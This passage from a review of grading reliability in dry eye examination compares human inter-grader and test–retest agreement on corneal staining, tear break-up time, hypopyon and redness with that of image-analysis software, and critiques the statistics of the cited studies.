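The ICC for break-up time in the original videos was only 0.30, even though all three observers saw the tear film break at the same point in each video and averaged three timings per eye. This suggests that much of the disagreement about break-up time comes from recognising the gap in the tear film, although a narrow range of break-up times among the patients would also lower the ICC.

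Mizukami and colleagues conclude that suitable enhancement lets general ophthalmologists match the diagnostic accuracy of specialists. Their results do not establish this, because the study had no reference standard and they calculated one ICC for all three observers together. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because there were so few observers, all of whom co-wrote the paper, and no confidence intervals. The researchers picked the best setting for each reading after seeing the results, so a second set of videos might show a smaller gain.

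### Why graders differ

Some graders set the boundaries between grades lower than others do. In *Automated Grading System for Evaluation of Superficial Punctate Keratitis*, one of three investigators gave the same images significantly higher scores than the other two did. One of Wolffsohn's 28 graders, an experienced clinician, was more extreme. Despite the training, this clinician gave every photograph but one an Oxford grade of 4 or 5, in both sessions, and averaged 20% more than the next highest grader. Wolffsohn and colleagues excluded these grades from the analysis, so the published results describe the other 27 graders, although patients who see such a clinician would still receive the higher grades.

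Two careful clinicians can see exactly the same dots on a cornea and still match it to different Oxford drawings. *Grading of corneal and conjunctival staining* (2003), which introduced the scheme, spaced the drawings by ratio rather than by equal numbers of dots. If two neighbouring drawings have 32 and 100 dots and a patient's cornea has 60, the cornea is closer to the 32-dot drawing by subtraction but closer to the 100-dot drawing by ratio.

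Graders may also give weight to different features. Wolffsohn and colleagues used software to measure eight features of each photograph, including the number of stained spots, their size and brightness, the area they covered and their height on the cornea. These features accounted for 75 to 79% of the variance in the panel's average Oxford grade, 80% on the NEI scale and 74% on the Sjögren's score. The number of spots and their height mattered most, accounting for 49% and a further 16% of the variance in whole-step Oxford grades. Grades were higher when the staining was centred near the middle of the cornea than when it was low down.

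The totals of 74–80% are probably too high. With only 20 photographs, eight features unrelated to the grades would still account for about 42% of the variance by chance. If all eight features were used in the calculation, the usual correction reduces the range to about 56–66%. The researchers describe the number and height of the spots as the key features that clinicians extract from the image, but a correlation cannot show what a clinician looks at. If severe staining tends to spread upwards from the lower cornea, height would predict the grades even of a clinician who ignored it.

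Averaging the panel's grades hides differences between its members. The panel's average Oxford and NEI grades correlated at 0.91 across the 20 photographs. For individual graders, the correlation between the two scales ranged from 0.07 to 0.67, so at least one person ranked the same corneas in almost unrelated orders on the two scales. Wolffsohn and colleagues suggest that some graders knew one scale better than another, and they advise using several graders in clinical trials. The results imply that a panel's average is a better reference standard for software than any one member's grades.

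Expectation can also shift a grade. In *Awareness of treatment* (*PLOS ONE*, 2019), Cardona and Esterich had 30 optometry students grade 24 photographs in three sessions, two weeks apart. Eight photographs showed redness, eight showed blood vessels at the edge of the cornea and eight showed corneal staining. The students marked severity on a 100-millimetre line, with reference drawings for grades 0 to 4 spaced 25 millimetres apart. Before the third session, the researchers falsely told them that some patients had since been treated successfully and others had gone untreated. The photographs were the same, and the researchers assigned the labels "treated" and "untreated" at random for each student.

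Between the first two sessions, the average grade for each condition changed by no more than 0.2 millimetres. In the third, the students graded staining labelled "treated" 3.6 millimetres lower than in the first session and staining labelled "untreated" 3.8 millimetres higher. The label alone therefore moved the grades apart by 7.4 millimetres, or about 0.3 of a grade. For redness, the gap was 11.7 millimetres, or nearly half a grade.

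Cardona and Esterich consider the effect unlikely to be clinically significant, because it is no larger than the usual variation when one person grades the same image twice. The 95% limits for repeat gradings of staining were about ±9 millimetres. Their conclusion is reasonable for a single patient. In a drug trial, however, random errors tend to average out over many patients, whereas a grader who knows which patients received the drug could shift the grades of all the treated eyes in the same direction. Experienced clinicians may be less suggestible than students. Software given only the photograph would avoid this bias, and so would a human grader who does not know which patients were treated.

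Experience seems to reduce the differences between graders only modestly. In Wolffsohn's panel, clinicians who had been qualified for longer tended to give Oxford grades closer to the group's average (the correlation between years of qualification and distance from the average was −0.38 with whole steps and −0.48 with half steps). The link was weaker on the other two scales and could have been due to chance. The number of patients with surface disease that a clinician saw each month had no detectable effect. Closeness to the average is an imperfect measure of skill, since the whole panel may grade too high or too low.

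### What identical photographs leave out

Panels grading the same photographs don't capture variation caused by differences in the procedure or changes in the eye. Wolffsohn and colleagues point out that fluorescein spreads from the damaged spots into the surrounding tissue, and using less of it limits the spread. Two clinics that use different amounts could therefore see different staining in equally damaged eyes. Clinicians who examine a patient in person also know the symptoms and can see how red the eye is, and Kourukmas and colleagues suggest that both may influence the grade.

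For these reasons, panels tend to understate how much results vary in the clinic. Suppose differences in the dye, the light and the eye itself add another 0.3 to the variance of an Oxford grade, as much as reading does. The 95% limits of agreement between two clinicians who see the patient on different days would then widen from ±1.5 grades to ±2.1. The choice of images can also make agreement look better. Sall and colleagues chose theirs to cover the full range of severity, which tends to raise weighted kappa.

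Photographs can make grading harder too. Wolffsohn and colleagues left filaments out of the Sjögren's score because their images were static. A clinician at a slit lamp can watch a strand move as the patient blinks, refocus, or lift an eyelid that covers the upper cornea. Some disagreement in panels may therefore come from information that the photographs lack.

Panels that grade severity reveal little about how far clinicians disagree over the diagnosis. In Wolffsohn's study, the software counted at least eight stained spots in every photograph, and more than 4,000 in one. If those counts are roughly right, all 20 corneas were above the diagnostic limit of five spots, and graders who disagreed by a whole Oxford grade could still have agreed that the staining was positive.

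## Repeat examinations of the same patients

Repeat examinations capture variation in the procedure and in the eye, which studies using shared photographs miss. The largest study of this kind, *The repeatability of tests for dry eye signs and symptoms* (DREAM Research Group, 2025), used data from DREAM (Dry Eye Assessment and Management), a trial of omega-3 supplements. It compared two visits about two weeks apart for 523 participants (1,046 eyes). The same physician examined each participant both times and ran the tests in the same order.

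The ICCs for the signs ranged from 0.53 for tear break-up time to 0.73 for corneal staining. The table shows how many eyes changed by an amount the researchers considered clinically significant. For the Schirmer test, the clinician hooks a strip of paper over the lower lid and records how many millimetres of it are wet with tears after five minutes.

| Test | Clinically significant change | Eyes that changed this much |
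|---|---|---|
| Tear break-up time | More than 2 seconds | 14.1% |
| Conjunctival staining | At least 2 points | 17.8% |
| Corneal staining | At least 3 points | 18.8% |
| Meibomian gland plugging and secretion | At least 2 points | 27.5% |
| Schirmer test | At least 5 mm | 29.9% |

Both visits took place before the trial's treatment began, so a doctor who saw only these results could have concluded that nearly one cornea in five had improved or worsened without treatment. Scores on the Ocular Surface Disease Index, a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, were no more stable, with an ICC of 0.64 and changes of 10 points or more in nearly 40% of participants.

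Break-up time had the lowest ICC of the signs, yet the fewest eyes crossed its threshold. This is probably because the patients were alike. *Association between lid margin collarettes and dry eye disease severity* reports that DREAM admitted people with moderate-to-severe disease who had signs as well as symptoms, so most of them probably had short break-up times. If the changes between visits were normally distributed, the 14.1% figure implies an error of about 1 second (one standard deviation) at each visit. With an ICC of 0.53, the eyes themselves would also differ by only about 1 second, which is little enough to keep the ICC low even when the error is small.

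Since each patient saw only one physician, DREAM cannot show how far physicians differ. Those differences may have raised the ICCs. If one physician always grades staining high, that physician's patients get high scores at both visits, and the ICC counts the excess as a real difference between eyes.

The two-week gap also mixes errors with real changes in the eye. Another DREAM analysis, reported by the trade news site Ophthalmology360, helps to separate them. It found an ICC of 0.81 for corneal staining between patients' right and left eyes, so a patient's two eyes resembled each other more than one eye resembled itself two weeks later. Errors that affect each eye separately, such as a miscounted dot, lower both ICCs, so they can account for no more than 0.19 of the total variance, whereas variation between visits accounted for 0.27. If the two analyses are comparable, at least 0.08 of the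 total variance, or nearly a third of the variation between visits, affected both eyes together. Possible causes include a dry week, a larger dose of dye, and stricter grading by the physician that day.

### An earlier study with one examiner

Kelly Nichols and colleagues at Ohio State University found staining much less repeatable. A single examiner tested 75 patients on two occasions. Healio's *Diagnosing, monitoring dry eye an inconsistent science* (2004) reported poor repeatability for the presence or absence of staining on the lower cornea.

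The results differ from DREAM's partly because the examiners had to answer different questions. A single faint dot appearing or disappearing can reverse a yes-or-no result for one zone, but it changes a total score by only about a point. Nichols and colleagues found better repeatability when they added up the scores for the different regions, although they still rated it only "fair".

In the same study, break-up time had "substantial" repeatability, which improved when the researchers averaged two timings. The Schirmer test became more variable as the strips got wetter, and even below 10 millimetres its repeatability was only moderate. These rankings depend on the sample as well as the test. In *Comparing automated and manual assessments of tear break-up time*, for example, the test–retest ICC for fluorescein break-up time in 43 people was substantial in the right eye but only moderate in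 the left.

Eyes may still change over a shorter gap. *Which Dry Eye Tests Are Best?* (Kinney, 1999), which appears to describe the Ohio State study, reports that 84% of the repeat visits took place within a week. Kinney suggests that dry eye may be better described as a "chronic fluctuating disorder", which would partly explain the poor results. Neither the Ohio State study nor DREAM can test that explanation, because the examiner never graded an unchanged eye twice.

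### Different examiners

The Sjögren's International Collaborative Clinical Alliance (SICCA), a registry of people examined for Sjögren's disease, had different ophthalmologists grade the same patients on the same day, which left little time for their eyes to change between examinations. Rose-Nussbaumer, Lietman and colleagues report results from four hospitals in the United States and India in *Inter-grader Agreement of the Ocular Staining Score*. At least two masked ophthalmologists, all trained in the registry's method, graded each participant. The ICC for the total ocular staining score was 0.91 in right eyes and 0.90 in left eyes. It was 0.86 and 0.90 for the cornea alone, and 0.77 and 0.81 for tear break-up time.

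The ICC for corneal staining was higher between two examiners on one day in SICCA than for one physician across two weeks in DREAM. Real change in the eyes could explain the difference, but so could the mix of patients. With identical errors, the ICC would rise from 0.73 to 0.88 if the eyes in SICCA varied about 1.6 times as much as those in DREAM. SICCA, a registry for suspected Sjögren's disease, may well include a wider range of staining than DREAM, a trial limited to moderate-to-severe dry eye. The SICCA figures also come from ophthalmologists who had learned one method, and clinicians without that training may agree less.

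Even with an ICC of 0.91, two ophthalmologists can also disagree about whether a patient's score is abnormal. If total scores in the registry had a standard deviation of 3 points, their scores for the same patient would be within about 2.5 points of each other 95% of the time. A score of 5 or more counts as abnormal, so one could record a normal score of 4 and the other an abnormal score of 6.

In *Reproducibility of Ocular Surface Staining* (2019), Rasmussen, Stone and colleagues studied 994 people at a clinic for dry eyes and mouth and reached a far less favourable conclusion. Average scores and their distributions differed between observers by much more than chance would explain, and the researchers called the consistency "very poor". Comparing observers' averages is a weaker test than having two people grade the same eye, since one observer may see sicker patients. They also followed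 some patients for a median of 5.5 years, and 35% of these changed between a normal and an abnormal eye result. The disease or its treatment could have changed the eye in that time, so the 35% is not an error rate.

Much of the disagreement in this clinic came from differences between the scales. For 308 people, or 31%, the Sjögren's ocular staining score and the older van Bijsterveld score gave conflicting results, because the first includes extra points for features such as merged patches on the cornea. People with at least one of these extra points had 3.66 times the odds of being classified as having Sjögren's disease. Clinics would have to use the same scale to remove this conflict, because more consistent reading would leave it in place.

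Rasmussen and colleagues estimate that variability in staining scores could change the classification of 5 to 10% of all patients. The scoring rules help to explain why this is so much lower than 35%. Under the Shiboski (2017) criteria, a person needs 4 points to be classified as having Sjögren's disease. Specific antibodies in the blood and inflammation in a salivary gland biopsy score 3 points each, while abnormal eye staining, a low Schirmer result and a low flow of saliva score 1 each. Staining therefore makes no difference for someone with both 3-point findings, who already qualifies, or for someone with neither, who can score at most 3. It is decisive only for a person who has exactly one 3-point finding and normal results for both tears and saliva. That person qualifies with a staining score of 5 but not with a score of 4.

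### How the procedure changes break-up time

Clinicians alter the tear film when they apply fluorescein to measure its break-up time. Johnson and Murphy (2005), in *The effect of instilled fluorescein solution volume*, measured break-up time in 46 people after applying different volumes of the dye. Increasing the volume from 1 to 2.7 microlitres lengthened break-up time, but increasing it to 7.4 made no further difference. *Automatic noninvasive tear breakup time (TBUT) and conventional fluorescent TBUT* found a similar effect in 24 healthy volunteers, whose break-up times were 26% longer with 7 microlitres than with 1 when the examiner applied the dye with a glass rod. An increase of that size would raise a reading from 4.2 seconds to 5.3, above the 5-second limit for diagnosis.

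Larger volumes of dye seem to have the opposite effect. In *Minimising instilled volume reduces the impact of fluorescein*, researchers measured how long the tear film took to break up in 41 people, first without dye, then with 1 microlitre, and finally with 15 to 30 microlitres from a conventional paper strip. The conventional dose shortened break-up time, and the small dose had less effect. Everyone had the tests in the same order, so the earlier tests could have influenced the later ones, despite the 15-minute gaps between them.

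Recording that a clinic "used a strip" does not show how much dye the patient received. Johnson and Murphy's method of wetting strips delivered less dye on average than a pipette set to 1 microlitre, but with a wider range. *Comparing Non-Invasive and Fluorescein Tear Break-Up Time* puts the ready-made drops used in other clinics at 25 to 75 microlitres. It lists dye volume and the choice between a live stopwatch and a video recording as possible reasons why studies disagree about whether dye shortens or lengthens break-up time.

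A fixed dose of dye would make readings more comparable between clinics, but it would not make them more repeatable within each clinic. Johnson and Murphy found no significant difference in repeatability between their methods of applying dye. Longer tear break-up times varied more from one reading to the next, and Johnson and Murphy advise averaging more readings than clinicians normally take, unless the break-up time is very short.

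Timing matters at several points in the test. Concentrated fluorescein absorbs some of its own light, so the tear film can look dim just after the dye goes in. *Tear Clearance Rate Assessment with a Modified Slit Lamp Biomicroscope* cites a finding that a 1% solution takes about 20 seconds to reach a useful brightness. Paugh, Tse and colleagues (2020), in *Efficacy of the Fluorescein Tear Breakup Time Test in Dry Eye*, had patients close their eyes for 30 seconds between readings, because unpublished data from their clinic suggested that the film breaks sooner when readings follow too closely. They also tested only between noon and 6 p.m. to limit changes over the day.

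Paugh and colleagues compared three ways of applying dye to the eye in 46 people, using two kinds of strip and 2 microlitres of liquid dye. An examiner timed tear break-up from video without knowing which method had been used. The method made no detectable difference in the 15 people without dry eye. Among the 31 with dry eye, the narrow strip gave different times from the other two methods, but only in those whose meibomian glands worked poorly.

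How the tear film was observed seems to have mattered more. For 2 microlitres of dye, the limit that best separated dry from normal eyes was 3.2 seconds on video. It was 6.05 seconds in a separate sample of 271 people from the same clinic, whose times did not come from the video method. A patient whose tear film lasts 4.5 seconds would be normal by the 3.2-second limit but dry by the 6.05-second limit. The samples contained different people, so the video may not explain the whole gap.

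In a Spanish study, *Agreement Between Tear Film Tests Performed by Novice Examiners* (Casares-Lopez, Granados-Delgado and colleagues, 2026), 50 students with only half an hour of training tested 61 young volunteers. They timed how long the tear film took to break up, both with fluorescein dye and without it, by watching the reflection of a ring pattern. The ICC between the two methods was 0.60, and the limits of agreement ran from about −16 to 19 seconds. By the usual limits of 5 seconds with dye and 10 without, 93% of volunteers had a normal result with dye and 74% without, so at least 12 of the 61 received conflicting results.

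Averaging three readings raised the ICC only to 0.67, and the researchers concluded that repetition had not helped. This is consistent with the advice from Johnson and Murphy, because averaging reduces the random error in one student's readings but not the effect of that student's habits or the difference between the two methods. The study had no experienced examiners for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the disagreement came from inexperience.

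### Finding pus behind a cloudy cornea

Some differences arise because the clinician cannot see the sign. In a severe infection of the cornea, white blood cells may sink to the bottom of the fluid-filled space behind it and form a layer of pus called a hypopyon. Patients with a hypopyon tend to have worse outcomes, but the infected cornea is often too cloudy to see through. *Detection and Measurement of Hypopyon* (Reddy, Ibukun and colleagues, 2026) compared slit-lamp examination with optical coherence tomography, which uses reflected light to build a cross-section of the eye.

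At an eye hospital in India, ophthalmologists examined patients at the slit lamp without seeing the scans. Two other ophthalmologists then graded the scans alongside photographs of the same eyes. They agreed on 77 of 79 eyes, for a kappa of 0.94, and settled the other two by discussion. In the end they found pus in 53 eyes, compared with 45 at the slit lamp. The slit-lamp examiners had not recorded nine of the 53 cases, and had recorded one that did not appear on the scans. Kappa between the two methods was 0.73.

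The extra cases probably include real pus that the cornea had hidden, but nobody sampled the fluid to confirm it. The photographs also helped the graders agree. With the scans alone, they disagreed on six eyes and kappa fell to 0.83. The comparison did not have several clinicians examine the same eye at the slit lamp, so it provides little evidence of how consistently they detect pus that way.

The lower eyelid also often blocked the scans. Reddy and colleagues excluded 71 of their initial 150 eyes for this reason, and the slit-lamp examinations had found pus in 27% of those 71. Holding the eyelid down during the scan should solve much of this problem, but the study did not test that.

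Measuring the height of the pus was harder than detecting it. In 21 eyes with a clear view, each grader's repeated measurements were almost identical, with ICCs of at least 0.977. Between the graders, the ICC for vertical height was 0.83 and the limits of agreement ran from −1.24 to 0.68 millimetres, even though each grader's figure was the average of three measurements. Earlier research that Reddy and colleagues cite found that the risk of infection spreading inside the eye was twice as great when the pus was 1 to 3 millimetres high as when it was under 1 millimetre, and four times as great above 3 millimetres. Two graders could therefore place the same scan in different risk groups. Software that drew the boundary the same way every time could reduce that disagreement, but it could not measure pus that is invisible in an ordinary slit-lamp photograph.

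### How much better reading could change

For corneal staining, DREAM and the earlier panel of 11 ophthalmologists allow a rough comparison of variation between visits with variation between graders. If DREAM's scores were totals on the 15-point NEI scale and changes between visits were normally distributed, an error variance of about 1.8 in each visit's score would account for the 18.8% of eyes that changed by at least 3 points. That variance includes real change, differences in procedure and each physician's own inconsistency, but not differences between physicians. In the panel, the variance between ophthalmologists grading the same mildly stained photograph was about 1.6.

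Suppose a different clinician sees a mildly stained eye at each visit. Reading adds 1.6 to the variance. The eye and the procedure add at most 1.8, and they add that much only if DREAM's physicians read with perfect consistency. In that case, reading would account for 1.6 of 3.4, or 47% of the error variance, and perfect reading would narrow the limits of agreement between visits from about ±5.1 points to ±3.7. If some of DREAM's variance came from inconsistent reading, software could remove a larger share.

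Better reading could therefore remove roughly half the error, and possibly more, when patients move between clinicians. A patient who always sees the same clinician would gain less, because a habit of grading high or low cancels out when that clinician compares two visits. The estimate is uncertain because the panel graded photographs of various surface diseases, and DREAM's physicians may have differed from one another more or less than the panel did. It also does not apply to break-up time, where the dose of dye and the method of observation can change the result before anyone judges the image.

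It also does not cover disagreement about which tests to perform. *Diagnosis of dry eye disease in clinical practice* (2026) found almost no agreement among eye care practitioners on the set of tests for diagnosing dry eye, in either 2018–2019 or 2023–2024. If one clinician stains the cornea and another does not, they can reach different diagnoses even if both read the eye well.

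## Counting and colour-measuring software compared with human graders

Before developers turned to deep learning, they wrote the rules for grading software by hand. A typical program ignored every part of a photograph below a certain brightness and counted the spots that remained. This method, called rule-based image analysis, may not remove all the variation in how people read a photograph, because in many of these programs a person still chooses the area to grade.

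### How the Düsseldorf program counts staining

Kourukmas and colleagues wrote their program in ImageJ, software that biologists commonly use to analyse images. They photographed 50 eyes with dry eye disease in a dark room, using the same camera and 2 microlitres of fluorescein each time. They developed the program on 20 of the photographs and tested it on the other 30. It works in six steps:

1. A person outlines the cornea by hand.
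2. The program keeps only the green part of the image, because fluorescein glows green, and increases the contrast.
3. It creates an artificial background from the image and subtracts it, to remove the iris, the pupil and the general glow of the tear film.
4. It sets a brightness threshold and turns every pixel above it white and every other pixel black.
5. It discards white particles that are too large or too irregular, because these could be mucus or patches of dye in the tears.
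6. It counts the particles that remain.

The size limit is 200 pixels. The program measures shape by circularity, which ImageJ calculates as 4π × area / perimeter². A perfect circle scores 1, and the program discards any particle below 0.7. Once someone has outlined the cornea, the process takes three to five seconds.

Kourukmas and colleagues chose the threshold method and both limits by trying them on the 20 development photographs. They made these judgements once, and the settings then applied to every later photograph, whereas a human grader has to judge each photograph afresh.

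### How the 22 graders did

Nine specialists, 11 residents (doctors training as specialists) and two medical students graded the 30 test photographs on the Oxford scheme. They all used the same model of tablet in a dark room, with the Oxford drawings below each photograph. Six to eight weeks later, they graded every photograph twice more, once as the original and once as a mirror image. Nobody had told them beforehand about the second session or the repeated images.

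Agreement between graders (kappa) was 0.462 in the first session and 0.426 across all the gradings. Agreement between repeated gradings by the same person was similar, at 0.436 for specialists and 0.417 for the others. Graders therefore agreed with their own earlier grades about as well as with their colleagues' grades. This suggests that most of the disagreement came from inconsistency between one reading and the next, and little from fixed habits of grading high or low. If so, a patient who always sees the same clinician could benefit from more consistent grading almost as much as one who changes clinician.

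Individual graders varied far more than one would expect from the group averages. The highest kappa within a grader, 0.831, came from a cornea specialist with about 30 years of experience, and the lowest, 0.155, came from a resident. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the specialist graded original and mirrored photographs in the same session, while the resident's gradings were made weeks apart.

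Kourukmas and colleagues also compared each person's grades with the group's most common grade for that photograph. The most experienced specialist matched it 75.6% of the time, while one resident and one student matched it only 25.6% of the time. The other student matched it 73.3% of the time, at least as often as eight of the nine specialists, so being a specialist seemed to be a poor predictor of agreement with the group.

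Most mismatches were by one grade. The paper's text reports seven misses of three grades and one of four, out of 1,980 gradings, but the percentages published for each grader add up to 100 only if there were 21 and four. Even the higher total of 25 is little more than 1% of the gradings. However, a miss of three grades could mean that a patient's light staining is graded as severe.

### Why the software's perfect kappa is weak evidence

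The software gave the same counts when Kourukmas and colleagues ran it again after six weeks and when they mirrored the photographs, so its kappa was 1.0. They contrast this with the moderate agreement among human graders and conclude that software ensures "higher consistency".

This contrast is weak evidence that the software grades better, because a program with fixed settings performs the same arithmetic each time and must produce the same count from the same file. Mirroring the image doesn't change the size, brightness or shape of any dot. A program that counted eyelashes instead of stained dots would also have a kappa of 1.0. Regrading tests whether a person's judgement changes between sessions, but for software it mainly confirms that the settings are the same.

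Kourukmas and colleagues did not photograph the same eye twice within a minute or two, which would have been a more demanding test. A small change in focus between the two photographs could push faint dots below the threshold, and a slight turn of the eye could move others out of view.

They also did not report having two people outline the same cornea. An outline drawn slightly too low might include the bright strip of tears along the lid. If the program sets its threshold from the outlined area, that strip could change which faint dots the program counts elsewhere on the cornea.

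The count could also be consistently wrong, so Kourukmas and colleagues compared it with the most common human grade for each photograph. The rank correlation was 0.91, which means the program put the photographs in nearly the same order of severity as the group of graders did. With only 30 photographs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.81 to 0.96.

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the results, so it would still be 0.91 if the program had missed exactly half the dots in every photograph. A careful count by hand would have revealed such an error, but the paper does not report a hand count.

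Kourukmas and colleagues write that software is at least as accurate as human grading. They did not report how closely each person's grades correlated with the most common grade, which they needed to do to support that claim.

### Where more consistent counts would matter

Kourukmas and colleagues think small differences between human grades are acceptable in practice and probably rarely change treatment, although misses of three or four grades are not negligible. They do not argue that clinics urgently need such a program. The study did not record treatment decisions, so their view on treatment is clinical opinion, but it is plausible, since a clinician may well prescribe the same drops for an Oxford grade of 2 as for a grade of 3.

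They expect the main benefit to be in clinical trials, especially those with many graders at different hospitals. A trial may have to detect a small average change in staining, and random grading errors make that harder. Suppose that reading adds 1.5 to the error variance of each score, that the eye, the procedure and the photograph together add another 1.5, and that the treatment helps every patient equally. The variance of the change between two visits is then 6. Perfectly consistent reading would cut it to 3, and the trial would need about half as many patients to detect the same average effect.

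### Other programs that count dots

In *Automated Grading System for Evaluation of Superficial Punctate Keratitis* (2015), John Rodriguez and colleagues converted the number of dots into a predicted grade on a clinical scale from 0 to 4:

predicted grade = 1.48 × log(number of dots) − 0.206

Using base-10 logarithms, 10 dots give a grade of 1.3 and 100 dots give 2.8, so each additional grade requires nearly five times as many dots.

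Three investigators graded 54 photographs to test the program. Their grades correlated with one another at 0.914 on average, and the program's grades correlated with their mean grades at 0.927. Because a mean is easier to match than one person's grades, a fourth investigator as good as the other three should correlate with it at about 0.94, so the program performed roughly as well as one more investigator.

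The correlation probably overstates how well the program would do in a clinic. Rodriguez and colleagues sorted 229 photographs into six levels of severity by the program's own scores, then chose nine from each level. This even spread raises the correlation. In the abstract, they also do not mention a separate set of photographs for testing the formula.

With this formula, missing half the spots lowers the predicted grade by only 0.45, whether the true number is ten or 400. A program can therefore match clinicians' grades well and still count too inaccurately to apply a limit of five spots.

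*Automation of dry eye disease quantitative assessment* (Brahim, Lamard and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar program that Bagbaba and colleagues developed and tested on 70 photographs. The slope of its formula is 1.32 instead of 1.48. The two formulas give almost identical grades for ten dots (1.26 and 1.27), and grades of 2.59 and 2.75 for 100 dots. Two teams arrived at similar formulas, which supports the logarithmic relationship between dots and grades, but does not show that their programs would find the same number of dots in the same photograph.

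### Measuring colour instead of counting

Counting works poorly when the dots run together. Two equal round dots that just touch have a combined circularity of 0.5, so the Düsseldorf program would discard both if its threshold joined them into one particle. It would also discard a large merged patch for exceeding the 200-pixel limit. The count could therefore fall as a cornea gets worse and its dots merge. Relaxing the limits would keep more of the merged staining but also count more mucus. Kourukmas and colleagues acknowledge that merged staining is difficult for software and suggest that deep learning could help.

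The roundness rule could also affect measurements of staining more in some diseases than in others. Brahim and colleagues report that Pellegrini and colleagues found rounder stained spots in graft-versus-host disease, where transplanted immune cells attack the patient's tissues, than in Sjögren's disease. A program that discards irregular particles might therefore undercount the staining in Sjögren's disease. Pellegrini's program avoids this problem by measuring the stained area as a fraction of the cornea's area. Its scores correlated less closely with the Oxford and NEI grades than the dot-counting programs' scores did, although the teams used different photographs.

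Software can also measure how green the cornea is. *Grading corneal fluorescein staining* (Dana, Amparo Pulido and Wang, 2019), a patent from the Massachusetts Eye and Ear Infirmary, describes one method. A person first selects part of the cornea. The program divides the selection into zones and leaves out any that contain a reflection of the lamp. It converts the colour of each remaining pixel into a hue, or position on the colour wheel, then turns the hue into a number and multiplies it by another property of the colour, such as its brightness. It uses the results for all the pixels to produce a score for greenness.

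Colour-measuring software can detect a merged patch of staining that a dot counter would discard. But dye in the tears is also green, so a watery eye might score higher than a dry one with the same damage. Excluding a zone with a reflection also excludes any staining in it.

Amparo and colleagues (2017) tested a computer-assisted index that scores staining from 0 to 100. One group of clinicians graded photographs on the NEI scale, and another group scored them with the index. Agreement between observers was 0.65 on the NEI scale and 0.99 with the index. Scores differed significantly between clinicians on the NEI scale but not with the index.

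The improvement is too large to dismiss, even though different people used the two methods. The figure of 0.99 comes from several people operating the software, so it includes some of the variation they introduce, unlike the Düsseldorf kappa of 1.0. It leaves out variation between photographs because everyone scored the same ones.

The two methods rated the severity of the staining differently. On the NEI scale, 65% of cases scored 12 to 15, the top quarter of the range, while on the index 61% scored 25 or less, the bottom quarter. The correlation between the two scores was 0.72, so each accounted for only about half of the variance in the other.

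This does not show that the software was wrong. Dana and colleagues argue that a zone reaches the maximum NEI grade too easily, so a badly damaged cornea can improve without its total score falling. Many cases were graded near the top of the NEI scale, which may also have contributed to the scale's low agreement figure. But a clinician cannot read an index of 25 as "mild" just because the number is low. The index would need its own severity cut-offs, based on patients' symptoms or outcomes, before it could guide treatment.

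### Software for redness

Early programs measured redness by comparing the amounts of red and green in a photograph of the white of the eye. Their results changed with the lighting and the camera, according to *Grading Scales of Conjunctival Inflammation* (Anghelache-Dobrescu, Toma and colleagues, 2025). Later programs correct the colours or measure the blood vessels, for example by the area the vessels cover.

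*Evaluating a new objective grading software for conjunctival hyperaemia* (Huntjens, Basi and Nagra, 2019) tested a commercial program from Advanced Ophthalmic Systems. The user selects an area of the conjunctiva, and the program finds the vessels, accounts for the lighting and converts pixel redness into a grade from 0 to 4, in steps of 0.1.

An experienced optometrist and an optometry student graded 30 photographs of the white of the eye and 24 of the inner eyelid, then graded them again about a week later. For the white of the eye, they used the software and two sets of reference pictures, the Efron scale (drawings graded from 0 to 4) and the Cornea and Contact Lens Research Unit (CCLRU) scale (photographs graded from 1 to 4). For the inner eyelid, they used only the software and the CCLRU scale.

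| Surface | Method | Range for 95% of the optometrist's repeat differences, around their mean | ICC between the two observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White of the eye | Efron drawings | ±0.62 | 0.959 |
| White of the eye | CCLRU photographs | ±0.50 | 0.853 |
| White of the eye | Software | ±0.13 | 0.995 |
| Inner eyelid | CCLRU photographs | ±0.78 | 0.944 |
| Inner eyelid | Software | ±0.10 | 0.999 |

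The software was more repeatable, but it did not remove all the variation. Huntjens and colleagues attribute the remaining differences between sessions to the choice of area, the only decision people made. That choice mattered more between the two observers than between sessions. For the white of the eye, 95% of the differences between the observers' software grades were within 0.39 of the mean difference, compared with 0.73 on the Efron scale, so the software narrowed the range by a little under half. A fixed rule for selecting the area might narrow it further.

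The ICCs may overstate the software's practical advantage. The photographs ranged from no redness to severe redness, which raises the ICC of any method. Their scores also spread up to twice as widely on the software's scale as on the CCLRU scale, which favours the software. The estimates are imprecise because there were only two observers. The 95% confidence interval for the CCLRU scale's ICC of 0.853 runs from 0.293 to 0.950.

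Huntjens and colleagues conclude that experienced clinicians can rely on software grades recorded by a novice. The novice in their study was a student who graded existing photographs, so the study did not test whether a novice using a slit lamp can choose the right lighting, focus and direction for the patient to look. The company provided the software and part of the funding.

A clinic that graded a patient by eye before treatment and with software afterwards could record a fall in redness when nothing had changed. In the second session, the optometrist's average redness grade for the white of the eye was 2.16 on the Efron scale and 1.81 with the software. Subtracting the average difference would not solve the problem, because the software's grade for a single photograph could be anywhere from about 1.6 lower to 0.9 higher than the Efron grade.

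### What 2025 and 2026 have added

Examiners were still drawing areas by hand in 2025. Anghelache-Dobrescu and colleagues note that the program from Advanced Ophthalmic Systems is semi-automated, because the examiner has to mark the conjunctiva. They also cite a 2022 comparison in which the program's repeatability figure was 0.15, compared with 1.70 for grading by eye. As in the earlier test, the software graded existing images.

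In *Conjunctival Vascular Metrics Using Automated Vessel Detection from Slit Lamp Images*, Wong, Ng and colleagues (2026) removed the hand-drawn outline. One neural network finds the conjunctiva and another finds the vessels within it. The score is the percentage of the conjunctiva that the vessels cover. Clinicians can inspect the vessel map to see what the program has measured, which they could not do if a network produced only a grade.

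Wong and colleagues compared this percentage with the Efron grades that two people gave to photographs of glaucoma patients. In the main set of 230 photographs, the percentage had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the average of the two grades. The correlation between the two people was 0.79, and Wong and colleagues describe the results as comparable. But by the same reasoning as for Rodriguez's program, an equally good third grader would be expected to correlate with the average at about 0.84, so the program followed the graders a little less closely than another person probably would.

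Graders can rank photographs similarly and still disagree on the grades. In a second set of 164 photographs, the two graders' rankings remained similar, with a correlation of 0.77, but one graded the photographs 0.71 of a grade higher on average than the other. Their ICC fell from 0.79 to 0.59. A fixed measurement would avoid this difference between graders, provided that it gave the same result for a second photograph of the same eye. Wong and colleagues did not report testing this.

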